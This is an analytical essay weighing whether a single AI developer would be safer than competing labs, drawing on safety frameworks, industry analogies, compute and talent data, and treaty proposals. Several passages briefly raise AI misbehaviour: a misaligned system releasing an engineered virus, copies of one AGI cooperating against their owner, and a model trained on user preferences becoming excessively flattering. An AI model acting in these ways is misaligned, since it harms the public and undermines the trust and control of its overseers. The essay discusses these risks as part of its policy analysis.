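Anthropic's reason is close to the one in the race models. If one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because of what rivals might do. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside the company, points out that the change was less abrupt than it looked, because Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones.

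Rivalry was only part of Anthropic's explanation. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also said that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in. Anthropic also thought that some of the strictest protections might be impossible without collective action. It cited a RAND report that calls security against the most capable hacking organisations "currently not possible".

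A monopoly might give scientists time to finish the slow studies, if the controller were willing to wait, but it would not make the tests clearer or the hackers less skilled.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has allowed the company to lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another frontier developer has released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. The reasoning is that safeguards on one model achieve less once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But if the other developer is very careless, OpenAI could lower its safeguards a lot and still be more protective.

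Two of the three leading companies have therefore stated in writing that their precautions depend partly on those of other developers. This is the most direct support for the first premise, though it concerns only what companies allow themselves to do. OpenAI's clause is a permission, and Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing even where it has made no promise.

A company can also slow down while it has close rivals. In August 2026 OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. It had just had a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability defined as critical in OpenAI's rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great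 cost and delays" to research from the accompanying security work. The delay does not seem to have hurt OpenAI's position much, because GPT-6 Astra still edged ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index. Competition evidently allows a pause of some weeks, but Gan's common rule would add more than four years.

The best documentary evidence on the second premise is a pledge from Anthropic. If it has a model that could automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The pledge lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The leading companies are only weeks apart, so nobody has seen whether Anthropic would keep the pledge, and Anthropic itself would decide whether its lead was large enough for the pledge to apply.

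### Drivers who want a lenient inspector

Economists have far more data on other industries, and one of the clearest cases against competition comes from vehicle emissions testing. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities in New York State, most of them private garages that also do repairs. A driver whose car fails has to pay for repairs or find another garage. A garage that illegally passes a polluting car can keep the driver as a profitable servicing customer for years, while other people breathe the exhaust.

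Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. Each additional competitor made less difference than the one before, but the effect continued up to the sixth.

Drivers in areas with many garages might own cleaner cars, so Bennett and colleagues used a change in testing methods. Mechanics test cars built before 1996 at the tailpipe, where they can easily cheat, for instance by testing a clean car in place of the dirty one. Newer cars report faults through an onboard computer. Competition increased leniency significantly more for the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate, and cleaner cars would not explain that difference.

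New garages, which had few customers and poor odds of survival, were more likely than established ones to become lenient in response to competition. Garages whose customers were unlikely to leave were less likely to respond this way. A monopoly could well be more honest in a market like this, and Bennett and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work that reaches the same conclusion.

AI resembles emissions testing when customers benefit from a missing precaution and other people bear the risk. Customers who want a model sooner and with fewer refusals may reward a developer that skips a safeguard. The resemblance ends when customers suffer the harm themselves, since a business would not want an AI agent that deletes its files. Competition also does not lead to misconduct in every market. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) presents a model in which markets with many small firms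 can resist misconduct if firms respond to newcomers by specialising, or if the wrongdoing provokes an emotional response.

### Reactors that lose money when they stop

Evidence from nuclear power, by contrast, suggests that competition need not make organisations less careful. When American states deregulated their electricity markets around 2000, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies, which had to sell their power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would ignore safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change over the same years at reactors that the utilities kept. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend that affected the whole industry.

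In a shorter account for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) reports that after reactors were sold, they had fewer fires, serious enforcement actions and unplanned power changes (a sign of malfunction), and their workers were exposed to less radiation. Such events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and the firmest conclusion is that safety didn't get worse. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had found that generation rose by 10 percentage points after the sales, and the extra running time might have been expected to cause more accidents.

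Hausman's explanation is that the new owners had more to lose from a shutdown. A reactor is cheap to run once built, so each day of operation in a competitive market brought in a large profit. A safety failure could stop that income for months. Regulated utilities charged prices based on their costs, which may have given them less reason to worry about a shutdown.

She qualifies the result in several ways. The data can't measure the risk of a meltdown directly. The law limits owners' liability for a catastrophic accident, so their private incentive to be careful is too weak on its own. The mechanism depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. An owner who expected to shut a reactor soon might also skip some repairs.

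The sales did not start a race. A reactor's owner gains no lasting dominance by being faster than other owners, whereas an AI developer might. The case still shows that operators under commercial pressure can be careful when someone can stop a careless one. It also counts against the second premise, because the utilities had more protection from competition and, if anything, worse safety records.

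### Banks with something to lose

Economists have argued for decades about whether competition makes banks take more risks. In 1990 Michael Keeley proposed that it does. A licence to run a bank in a protected market is worth a lot of money, and a bank that fails loses it. He argued that as American banks faced more competition, their licences lost value, so their shareholders had less reason to avoid failure, especially since deposit insurance covered much of the loss.

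Keeley tested this on large American banking groups in the 1970s and 1980s, using the ratio of market value to book value of assets as a sign of market power. Banks with more market power held more capital against losses. They also paid less interest on large deposits that insurance did not fully cover, so depositors apparently thought them safer.

John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló replied in 2005 that this account leaves out the borrowers. As an invented example, suppose a firm borrows 100 and can invest it in one of two projects. The safe project returns 120. The risky project has a 90% chance of returning 122 and otherwise returns nothing, in which case the firm can't repay.

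- Competing banks charge little interest, so the firm owes 101. The safe project leaves it with 19, and the gamble is worth 18.9 on average, so it chooses the safe project.
- A bank without competitors demands 115. The safe project now leaves the firm with 5 and the gamble is worth 6.3, so the firm gambles. The bank still prefers the higher rate, because 90% of 115 is 103.5.

The monopoly bank makes more money and has a riskier loan. Boyd and De Nicoló's theoretical model shows that market power could make banking more dangerous, but not how often it does. Both mechanisms could also operate at once, and a bank that charges more has more income to cover its losses when some borrowers fail.

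Keeley's idea may be the best reason in this evidence to expect a lone AI developer to be careful, because such a developer would have a very valuable position to protect. New garages with few customers were more willing to cheat, which fits the same pattern, as does Hausman's warning that her findings may not hold for reactors that are about to close. Boyd and De Nicoló's reply may also have a counterpart in AI. If a controller charged high prices or refused many customers, some might download open-weight models with no safeguards.

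### Pressure without a competitor

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through a joint. The US space agency, NASA, was the only American organisation that launched astronauts, and it was not racing anyone to make that launch.

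The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), and the forecast was much colder. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their own engineers. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had done so to accommodate a major customer.

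The commission also blamed the schedule. NASA flew nine shuttle missions in 1985 and was aiming for 24 a year by 1990. The government had made the shuttle its main way of reaching space, so delays to it held up satellites, scientific probes and military missions. The commission found that relying on one launch system had created relentless pressure to fly more often, and it recommended that the country avoid such reliance in future. A single AI developer could likewise face the deadlines of every ministry, army and hospital that depended on it.

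NASA's managers also underestimated the danger. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 flights, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

The Challenger accident is a clear counterexample to the idea that an organisation will listen to its engineers as long as no rival is about to overtake it. But one accident can't establish that monopolies are more dangerous than competitors, and NASA did have some competition, as Europe's Ariane rocket competed with the shuttle for commercial satellites.

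### How closely these industries resemble AI

Organisations in all these cases took care to avoid whatever would harm them soon. A garage that failed too many cars lost customers, a reactor that stopped lost a day's income, and NASA faced embarrassment whenever it postponed a launch. AI companies also suffer quickly from some failures, such as a model that leaks customers' data or wrecks their software, and competition probably makes developers more careful about those. A developer that risks losing control of a very powerful system suffers no harm until it happens, so competition offers little reward for preventing it.

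These industries also have safeguards that AI mostly lacks. Inspectors can close a reactor, and small failures happen often enough for operators to learn from them before a large one. None of the comparisons involves the change that supporters of a worldwide AI monopoly propose. Bennett and colleagues compared garages with more and fewer neighbours, and Hausman compared regulated with unregulated prices.

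Companies' own statements and the emissions tests support the first premise reasonably well, at least as a claim about what rivalry can do. The second premise has much less support. A valuable position may make an organisation cautious, but the utilities and NASA had fairly secure positions and were not especially careful.

### What rivals do for each other's safety

Competitors can also push each other to be safer. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top" and offers its own policy as an example. Within a few months of the policy's first version, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require such documents. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own influence, but a lone developer would have had no competitors to follow its example or to embarrass it if it had published nothing. Competitors can also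 copy each other in being less careful, and the same frameworks now include clauses that let companies relax their commitments when rivals do.

Rivals also have the skill to find faults in each other's systems and a reason to publicise them. Forethought argues that if one project replaced several, fewer people outside it would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. Government inspectors could do some of this work, but they would depend on the organisation they were inspecting for most of their knowledge of frontier systems.

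Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, think that a concentrated industry may take more account of accidents and misuse, since it faces less pressure to hurry. But they also expect weaker competition to remove some of the pressure to make good products. On their view, a monopoly would therefore need more supervision than a competitive industry, and they want regulators to set safety and quality standards and perhaps treat the leading developers like public utilities.

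Customers can reward safety only if they can recognise it. They notice an unreliable assistant within days, but hardly anyone could check a technical argument that a system has no hidden aims. If nobody checks such arguments on customers' behalf, a developer may gain more from appearing safe than from making its systems safer. A government institute or an independent auditor could do this checking, which would make competition on safety more plausible.

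### Racing inside one project

Merging several companies might not end the rivalry among their employees. Teams in one project may compete for compute, staff and credit, and the first to produce an impressive result may get more of all three. Google had two leading AI groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, until it merged them in 2023. In 1952, the US government founded a second nuclear weapons laboratory, at Livermore, partly to give the one at Los Alamos some competition.

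Strong rewards for beating colleagues can have the same effect as strong rewards for beating other firms. Bennett and colleagues warn that such internal competition could make employees more willing to use illicit means. If the head of an AI project promised the next large training run to the highest-scoring team, every team would have a reason to rush its safety tests.

A single controller has better tools against a race between its own teams than a government has against a race between companies. It sets the budgets, can order teams to share their safety findings, and can stop one team without handing the lead to a foreign competitor. But it would lose the comparisons that outside rivals provide, and its managers might encourage internal competition to replace them.

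### More projects, more chances of failure

Another argument for centralisation is that every additional project building very powerful AI adds danger, even if each is as careful as a lone developer would be. Any of them might build a misaligned system, and one such system could be enough to cause a catastrophe. If each project independently had a 5% chance of building one, the chance that at least one project would do so is 5% with one project, 14% with three and 23% with five.

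The 23% total for five projects is correct only if they fail independently. Frontier developers use similar methods, so they may well share blind spots. If half of each project's risk came from a flaw common to all of them, the total would be about 14%. If all of it did, the total would be the same as for a single project.

If each new system brings danger, as this argument holds, a monopoly that built five very different systems could run as much risk as five companies that built one each. Centralisation reduces the danger only if the controller builds fewer systems, or studies each one properly before starting the next. Vipra and Korinek add that if one or a few AI models served the whole economy, their weaknesses would affect all of it.

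More projects also mean more chances of finding a solution. If five projects each had an independent 40% chance of discovering a reliable way to align powerful AI, there would be a 92% chance that at least one succeeded. The successful company would have to share its method for everyone to benefit, and it might prefer to keep such a valuable method secret. Even if it did, it could use its aligned systems to examine other developers' models. It would also have shown that safe development was commercially possible, so its competitors could not credibly claim otherwise.

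Much therefore depends on whether a misaligned system can do more harm than an aligned one can prevent. People who want fewer projects tend to think that attack is easier than defence. For example, an aligned system that arrived three months before a misaligned one might still be unable to stop it from releasing an engineered virus. People who want several projects reply that powerful aligned systems elsewhere could help to contain a misaligned one, whereas if a monopoly's only system were misaligned, there would be no other powerful system to oppose it.

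The balance may change as AI improves. While failures are survivable, projects can learn from each other's mistakes, and the benefits of having several may well outweigh the risks. Once a single failure could be irreversible, each extra project becomes much harder to justify. That would favour several developers early on and very few later, although by then each developer would be richer, more powerful and harder to persuade to stop.

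## Would economies of scale and scarce talent produce a monopoly on their own?

The third premise requires one body to gain control of the largest computing processes. A government could arrange this by merging or nationalising developers, but it might also happen through competition, if large developers have such an advantage over small ones that only one survives. In September 2023 this looked plausible, because OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. Fourteen months later, Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, counted 16 developers with models better than the original GPT-4. They still took the possibility of a monopoly seriously, because the cost of competing at the frontier was rising fast.

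### How a large developer could pull ahead

Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Korinek and Vipra divide a developer's costs into three parts. Pretraining is very expensive but happens once per model, adapting the model to a particular kind of work costs much less, and answering each request costs very little. One model can write code, plan holidays and give health advice, so its developer can spread the cost of pretraining across many industries.

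As an invented example, suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and one cent per answer to run:

| Answers sold | Training cost per answer | Running cost per answer | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 10 cents | 1 cent | 11 cents |
| 100 billion | 1 cent | 1 cent | 2 cents |
| 1 trillion | 0.1 cents | 1 cent | 1.1 cents |

At three cents an answer, a company that sells 100 billion answers makes $1 billion in profit. A rival with an equally good model and a tenth of the sales loses eight cents on every answer. The larger company can spend its profit on a bigger training run, which gives it a better model, more customers and more money for the next run.

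Size also helps a company secure chips and researchers. A chipmaker with more orders than it can fill has good reason to favour a customer that can commit billions of dollars years ahead. Google is large enough to design its own chips. Researchers like to work where there is plenty of compute and where their colleagues are good, so newcomers often have to pay extra to lure them away. A leader can also try to cut off its rivals' funding. When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, it insisted that its investors not invest in competing companies.

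The example also shows how rising training costs could reduce the number of companies. Suppose customers buy a trillion answers a year at two cents each. After running costs, that leaves $10 billion, enough to pay for ten training runs, so ten companies could survive. But Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier models has roughly tripled every year. After two years at that rate, a training run would cost more than $9 billion, and the same market could support only one company.

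Korinek and Vipra call this "a growing force towards natural monopoly". But the market is growing too, and if customers spent ten times as much, there would again be room for several companies. They think it is unclear whether costs or the market will grow faster. Some smaller developers have already given up. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI as part of a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with the start-ups Adept and Character.AI. Korinek and Vipra suspect rising costs played an important part in all three.

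### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve at lower total cost than two or more firms. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, one firm is cheaper than two when C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where Q₁ and Q₂ add up to Q. For example, one company might supply 100 billion answers for $2 billion, while two companies supplying 50 billion each would spend $3 billion in total because each has to train a model.

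*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates a natural monopoly with a factory that can make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. A second factory would waste money, and competition would push the price down to the cost of making one more ball, so neither owner would recover the cost of building a factory. AI partly fit this pattern in 2024. Korinek and Vipra note that developers' prices that year barely covered the cost of running their models.

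Goldstein and Salib nonetheless argue that AI is not a monopoly, "natural or otherwise". Their first reason is the size of the market. If customers in the example buy a trillion answers, two companies together spend $12 billion where one would spend $11 billion, and a 9% difference is too small to drive either out. As a real example, they compare a training cost of perhaps $1 billion for OpenAI's GPT-5 with about $5 billion for serving users and $13 billion in revenue in 2025.

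The $1 billion figure leaves out most of what OpenAI spends on research, since its researchers run many experiments before a final training run. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving customers, which implies around $8 billion of research compute, or more than half of that year's revenue. If two companies each did that much research and shared OpenAI's customers, they would together spend about 50% more on compute than OpenAI did alone.

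Goldstein and Salib also point out that once a factory reaches capacity, a second firm may be able to build the next one as cheaply as the first firm could. This argument applies better to data centres than to models, because a developer that runs out of capacity can copy its finished model to a new data centre, while a new competitor has to train its own.

So if every company sold the same product, AI would probably pass the test for a natural monopoly. The better arguments that a monopoly would not form are that the products differ and soon go out of date. Some customers prefer Claude's manner or its code, others prefer ChatGPT's mathematics, and many will pay for both. A developer has to win its customers again with each generation of models. Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and in 2017 it had more money and computing power than any start-up,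 but OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it. Elon Musk's xAI had one of the three best models within 17 months of its founding.

Imitating a leading model is also cheap. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. GPT-4 cost OpenAI over $100 million, while the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train V3, a better model, in 2024 (not counting the research behind it). They argue that a railway company would have gained little by building first if the cost of laying track had fallen that fast in the nineteenth century.

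These arguments about prices and choice are less reassuring to someone who fears a catastrophe, because the followers that stop a leader from overcharging also reach its dangerous capabilities a few months later. Goldstein and Salib count fast innovation as a benefit, and they would tolerate the waste of several companies doing similar research because nobody knows which approach will work. A supporter of monopoly wants a controller that can slow down, but a leader can't do that in a market where it would lose its customers within months.

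### Users, data and habit

Social networks became concentrated partly because of network effects, in which each new user makes a service more valuable to the others. AI has only weak network effects, since a person gains almost nothing when a stranger joins ChatGPT. But a popular assistant collects more conversations, which its maker can train on.

Goldstein and Salib doubt that learning from users matters much. Developers now improve their models mainly by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so they need well-designed problems more than they need users. Too much training on users' preferences can make a model worse, as OpenAI discovered in 2025 when one of its models became excessively flattering. Korinek and Vipra also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who found that if extra data quickly becomes less useful, learning from users can help a company that is behind more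 than the leader.

User data could become important again. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert identifies an area where closed laboratories could outperform open-weight models, possibly by training directly on users' feedback. Someone who downloads a model and runs it privately sends no feedback to its maker. An AI agent that does a week of office work also leaves a much more detailed record of what went wrong than a short chat does.

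So far, a lead in users has not produced a lead in capability. ChatGPT and its sister products have about a billion users, far more than Claude, yet the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic were equally capable in late November. People are slow to change assistants, which may protect a company's sales for a while, but it doesn't stop a competitor from training a more powerful model.

### A company staffed by copies of one AI

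Companies stop growing partly because large groups of people are hard to manage. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, the computer engineer Wei Dai argues that AGI would remove this limit.

Larger firms already have an advantage in many industries. Monopolies in different industries can also gain by merging, because each can then supply the other at cost instead of adding a profit margin. But coordination problems grow faster than the number of employees. Ten employees form 45 pairs who might misunderstand or mistrust each other, and a hundred form 4,950. Managers have to check whether people are working, employees hide bad news, and departments fight over budgets.

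If every worker were an AGI that wanted only what the chief executive wants, no worker would have a private interest to pursue, so most of these costs would disappear and the company could keep growing. Wei Dai sees no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI should not run an entire economy. A country organised this way might out-compete those that refused.

The argument explains why companies might become enormous, but not why there would be only one. If three companies had equally good AGI, all three could expand in the same way. One would pull away quickly only if its AI were much better than the others'. With similar systems, the largest company might still have lower costs, but its advantage would build up slowly, and governments would have time to react. Size may also have other limits, since thousands of copies of one system would share the same blind spots and might produce fewer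 new ideas than a variety of specialised systems.

Wei Dai also assumes that the AGI workers reliably do what the chief executive wants. A company that had achieved this would have solved much of the alignment problem, which is the main reason for wanting a monopoly. If it had not, it would be handing its whole business to copies of a system that might cooperate against it. A monopoly that arose this way would therefore come too late to help with the most dangerous period of development.

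### Research that speeds itself up

Wei Dai's argument lacks a large capability lead, but AI that speeds up AI research could produce one. Korinek and Vipra call this process an intelligence feedback loop and expect it to widen a lead as long as further progress does not become difficult too quickly.

Suppose two developers are on the same path, with one three months ahead. Once a developer reaches a certain capability, it can automate its research and make progress ten times as fast. In the three months before its rival reaches that point, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in two and a half years without automation.

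The rival then speeds up too. If both continue at ten times the old pace, the rival is still three months behind, but three months now means a much larger gap in capability. That gap grows if the leader keeps accelerating, and shrinks if each new advance is so much harder than the last that both slow down.

Several things could weaken the loop. Automated researchers still need compute for their experiments, so a clever system with few chips might lose to a less clever one with many. A leader that sells its best model also lets competitors use it in their own research. Korinek and Vipra suggest that governments could require leading developers to share research results and give outsiders prompt access to their best tools, but acknowledge that this could conflict with safety. AI already does a lot of work at all the leading companies, and it has not yet put any of them far ahead of the others.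 The loop may become much stronger once AI can do all of the research without people.

Automated research is the most plausible way for the market to produce a monopoly, and it should worry people who want a monopoly for the sake of safety. The first company to automate research would win, and there is no reason to expect that company to be the most careful one. Developers who believe that AI will end in a monopoly also have more reason to race and take risks before it does. Korinek and Vipra recall that many digital platforms lost money for years because each hoped to be the survivor and eventually earn monopoly profits. In Gan's model, this kind of contest for a prize creates most of the pressure to hurry.

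### The single team that Hassabis wanted

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, hoped to avoid a race to build AGI by bringing the best people together. According to *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography, he imagined a group of elite scientists working in seclusion until they had built a safe superintelligence. People compared the idea to the Manhattan Project. If almost everyone capable of building AGI belonged to one team, that team would have few competitors.

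In 2014 Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google to get the money and computing power his team needed. Musk had invested in DeepMind and tried to buy it himself. The following year, Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and heard about DeepMind's plans. Musk then founded OpenAI with Sam Altman and others, and Hoffman backed it. Hassabis felt that they had betrayed him. Effron notes in *Unpacking DeepMind's Quest for SuperIntelligence with Demis Hassabis' Biographer* that Hassabis had tried to prevent the AI race and is now one of its central figures.

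Concern about safety helped break up the team. In *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, an interview with Mounk, Mallaby says that the early discussions about OpenAI were all about being more responsible than DeepMind. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI because they thought it was not safe enough. Each group wanted careful people to control powerful AI, and trusted itself most to do so. Ambition and personal dislike also played a part, but even without them, a single voluntary team would have lasted only as long as everyone able to build AGI trusted its leaders.

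Hassabis did not have full control of his own team either. The agreement with Google included an ethics committee separate from the company's management. Mallaby tells Goldsmith in *The Many Challenges of AI Safety* that Google went back on this, and that Hassabis secretly pressed for an independent board from 2016 to 2019 without success. He and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman also tried to take DeepMind out of Google. Axios reports in *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* that Hoffman pledged $1 billion towards this. Lawyers and bankers worked on it for three years, but Google kept DeepMind. Even if OpenAI had never existed, the single team would have answered to Google, which owned its computers.

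### Why researchers leave, and what they take with them

Few people have trained a frontier model, and learning how takes years. Spending more money therefore adds few experts in the short run, and companies mostly bid for the same people. In 2025 Meta built a new laboratory by recruiting from its competitors, and OpenAI's Sam Altman complained that it was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

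The career of Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, shows how little a company can do to keep someone. As 钛媒体 recounts in *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026), Shazeer left Google in 2021 after it refused to release a chatbot he had helped build, and started Character.AI. Google brought him back in 2024 in a deal worth about $2.7 billion and made him co-leader of its Gemini models. In June 2026, less than two years later, he left for OpenAI.

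*Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reports that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for predicting the shapes of proteins, left Google for Anthropic in the same week. A month earlier, Anthropic had hired Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI.

Researchers who join a competitor take what they have learned with them, even though they can't legally take code or confidential documents. Much of this knowledge is about what didn't work, which companies seldom publish. If a developer tests 20 ways of training a model at a cost of $10 million each and only one succeeds, a researcher who remembers which one can save the next employer up to $190 million. Trade secret law forbids some of this, but it is hard to prove where an idea came from. California courts also won't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, and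 both OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in the state.

Talent can therefore both strengthen a leader and create its rivals. The best laboratory attracts good researchers because it has the most compute and the most interesting colleagues. Those researchers then become valuable to everyone else, and some would rather run their own company, which investors are willing to fund. In December 2026 Jeff Dean, until recently Google's chief scientist, raised $1.2 billion for Discovery Loop, a company with 43 employees that aims to speed up science with AI, according to a Financial Times report relayed by AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*.

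That sum would pay for about nine days of the compute that OpenAI plans to buy in 2026. A small group of brilliant people could once build a leading laboratory from very little, as DeepMind's founders did, but a new company now needs a much richer backer to reach the frontier. Even money and talent together may not be enough, since Meta had both in 2025 and has not joined the three leading companies.

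Losing famous researchers may not be disastrous for a large company. In June, *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the departures had raised doubts about whether Google could stay at the frontier, as its models no longer topped the leaderboards. But in October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored the same as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on an index by the research company Artificial Analysis. Google presumably did much of the work on that model before Shazeer and Jumper left, so any damage might take longer to appear.

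#### When the researchers are AI systems

Automated research would make scarce people less important. A company can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips allow, and the copies can't leave for a competitor. What they learn stays on the company's computers. If AI systems make most of the discoveries, employees who leave will also understand fewer of them. Knowledge would then spread less through people changing jobs, which has been one of the main ways it moves between developers, and having the most compute would matter more.

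Automation could also help newcomers. A start-up could enter the industry with a few people and a lot of rented chips instead of hundreds of specialists, provided that somebody would sell it a good enough AI researcher. Theft would also become more serious, because a spy who copied the weights of an automated researcher would obtain an entire workforce, whereas a rival that recruits one person today gets only what that person knows.

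### Who has the chips

No developer is close to having most of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimates how much the five best-equipped developers were using at the end of 2025. It measures this in equivalents of the H100, a widely used chip made by Nvidia:

| Developer | Compute in use (H100 equivalents) | 90% confidence range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
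| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI has about 28% of these five developers' total compute. Its share of the world's AI compute is only 10 to 15%, and Epoch AI thinks the five together probably use less than half. The rest runs other companies' models, recommendation systems and much else. But the leading developers' compute is growing faster than the world total. OpenAI's increased about 17-fold in two years, and its revenue and investors are paying for more.

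Developers don't necessarily own the chips they use. OpenAI rents almost all of its compute from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Google and Amazon. Ownership is more concentrated than use. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and three quarters of Google's share is chips it designed itself. Epoch AI also found that Chinese companies own just over 5%.

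Google therefore looks like the company most likely to gain a monopoly through compute. It has its own chips and data centres and a frontier laboratory. It also has large profits from advertising, while Axios reports that OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026. If investors lost patience with AI, Google could continue when companies that depend on outside money had to cut back.

Yet Google rents chips to Anthropic, one of its two closest rivals. SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI company, rents some of its chips to both Anthropic and Google. Renting out chips lets a cloud company earn money from a competitor's success, and if it refused, another cloud company could take the business. This could change if one developer's AI became so valuable that its owner preferred to keep every chip for itself.

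There is more concentration further up the supply chain. In early 2024 the bank Wells Fargo estimated that Nvidia had 98% of the market for graphics processors in data centres, though Google's chips are now a serious alternative. Even a near-monopoly over chips doesn't give Nvidia a monopoly over AI, because it makes its money by selling to everyone. It also has a reason to keep several developers in business, since a single large customer could demand lower prices.

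### How far behind the followers are

The market is most concentrated at the very top, but the followers are close behind. In October, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported Artificial Analysis's scores for the newest models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google, at 53 each. Moonshot had promised to release the model's weights within two weeks, and no model due to become open-weight had come so close to the frontier before.

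Raschka calculated a lag of about three months for Kimi in December, a little shorter than the four-month average Epoch AI gave for the best open-weight models since January 2026. Open-weight developers took longer to catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from early 2023. SemiAnalysis, a research company that covers the chip industry, found with its own tests that they did not match it until July 2024.

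The gap may be wider than these averages suggest. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 tests and found that open-weight models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train their models to do well on public tests, which makes a trailing model look better than it is. Private tests are probably the better guide to how a model will handle unfamiliar work.

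Even a lag of ten months would limit what a market monopoly could achieve. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google became one company tomorrow, it could pause for less than a year before others matched its models. To keep its customers, it would have to stay ahead by developing new models at nearly the present speed.

The followers might not keep up forever. Companies often give their models away because they are behind and can't charge much for them. Meta could afford to give away its Llama models because it earns its money from advertising. As training becomes more expensive, fewer companies will be able to spend billions of dollars on a model that anyone can download, and Lambert argues in Interconnects that only real revenue attracts further investment. A company that catches up with the leaders may also decide to start charging. If a few of these companies stopped releasing their weights, the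 gap between the best models and those anyone can download could widen quickly, even if the technology remained as easy to copy as it is now.

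## How could a monopoly over large-scale compute be created and enforced?

Competition has left several AI developers within months of each other, so a monopoly would probably arise only if someone deliberately created one. They would have to bring the largest computing processes under one body and stop everyone else from reaching the same capabilities another way. The published plans focus on centralizing the computing, which is politically difficult. Keeping rivals out may be even harder, because AI keeps getting cheaper to build.

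### One laboratory for the whole world

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the most sweeping plan, a treaty that would give one institution, MAGIC, the exclusive worldwide right to train AI models above a compute threshold. They suggest 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. Other developers could still build smaller, specialised models.

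Member governments would enforce the ban by requiring cloud companies to refuse any larger training run, and would check each other's compliance. Later they would also keep a directory of AI chips and block exports of chips, chip designs and chipmaking machines to countries that stayed outside the treaty or broke it. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that the ban on large runs needs no new monitoring at home, because cloud companies already track how much compute their customers use. That may work for a start-up that rents its chips, but Google trains models in its own data centres and would be enforcing the ban against itself. Governments would therefore need their own inspectors from the start.

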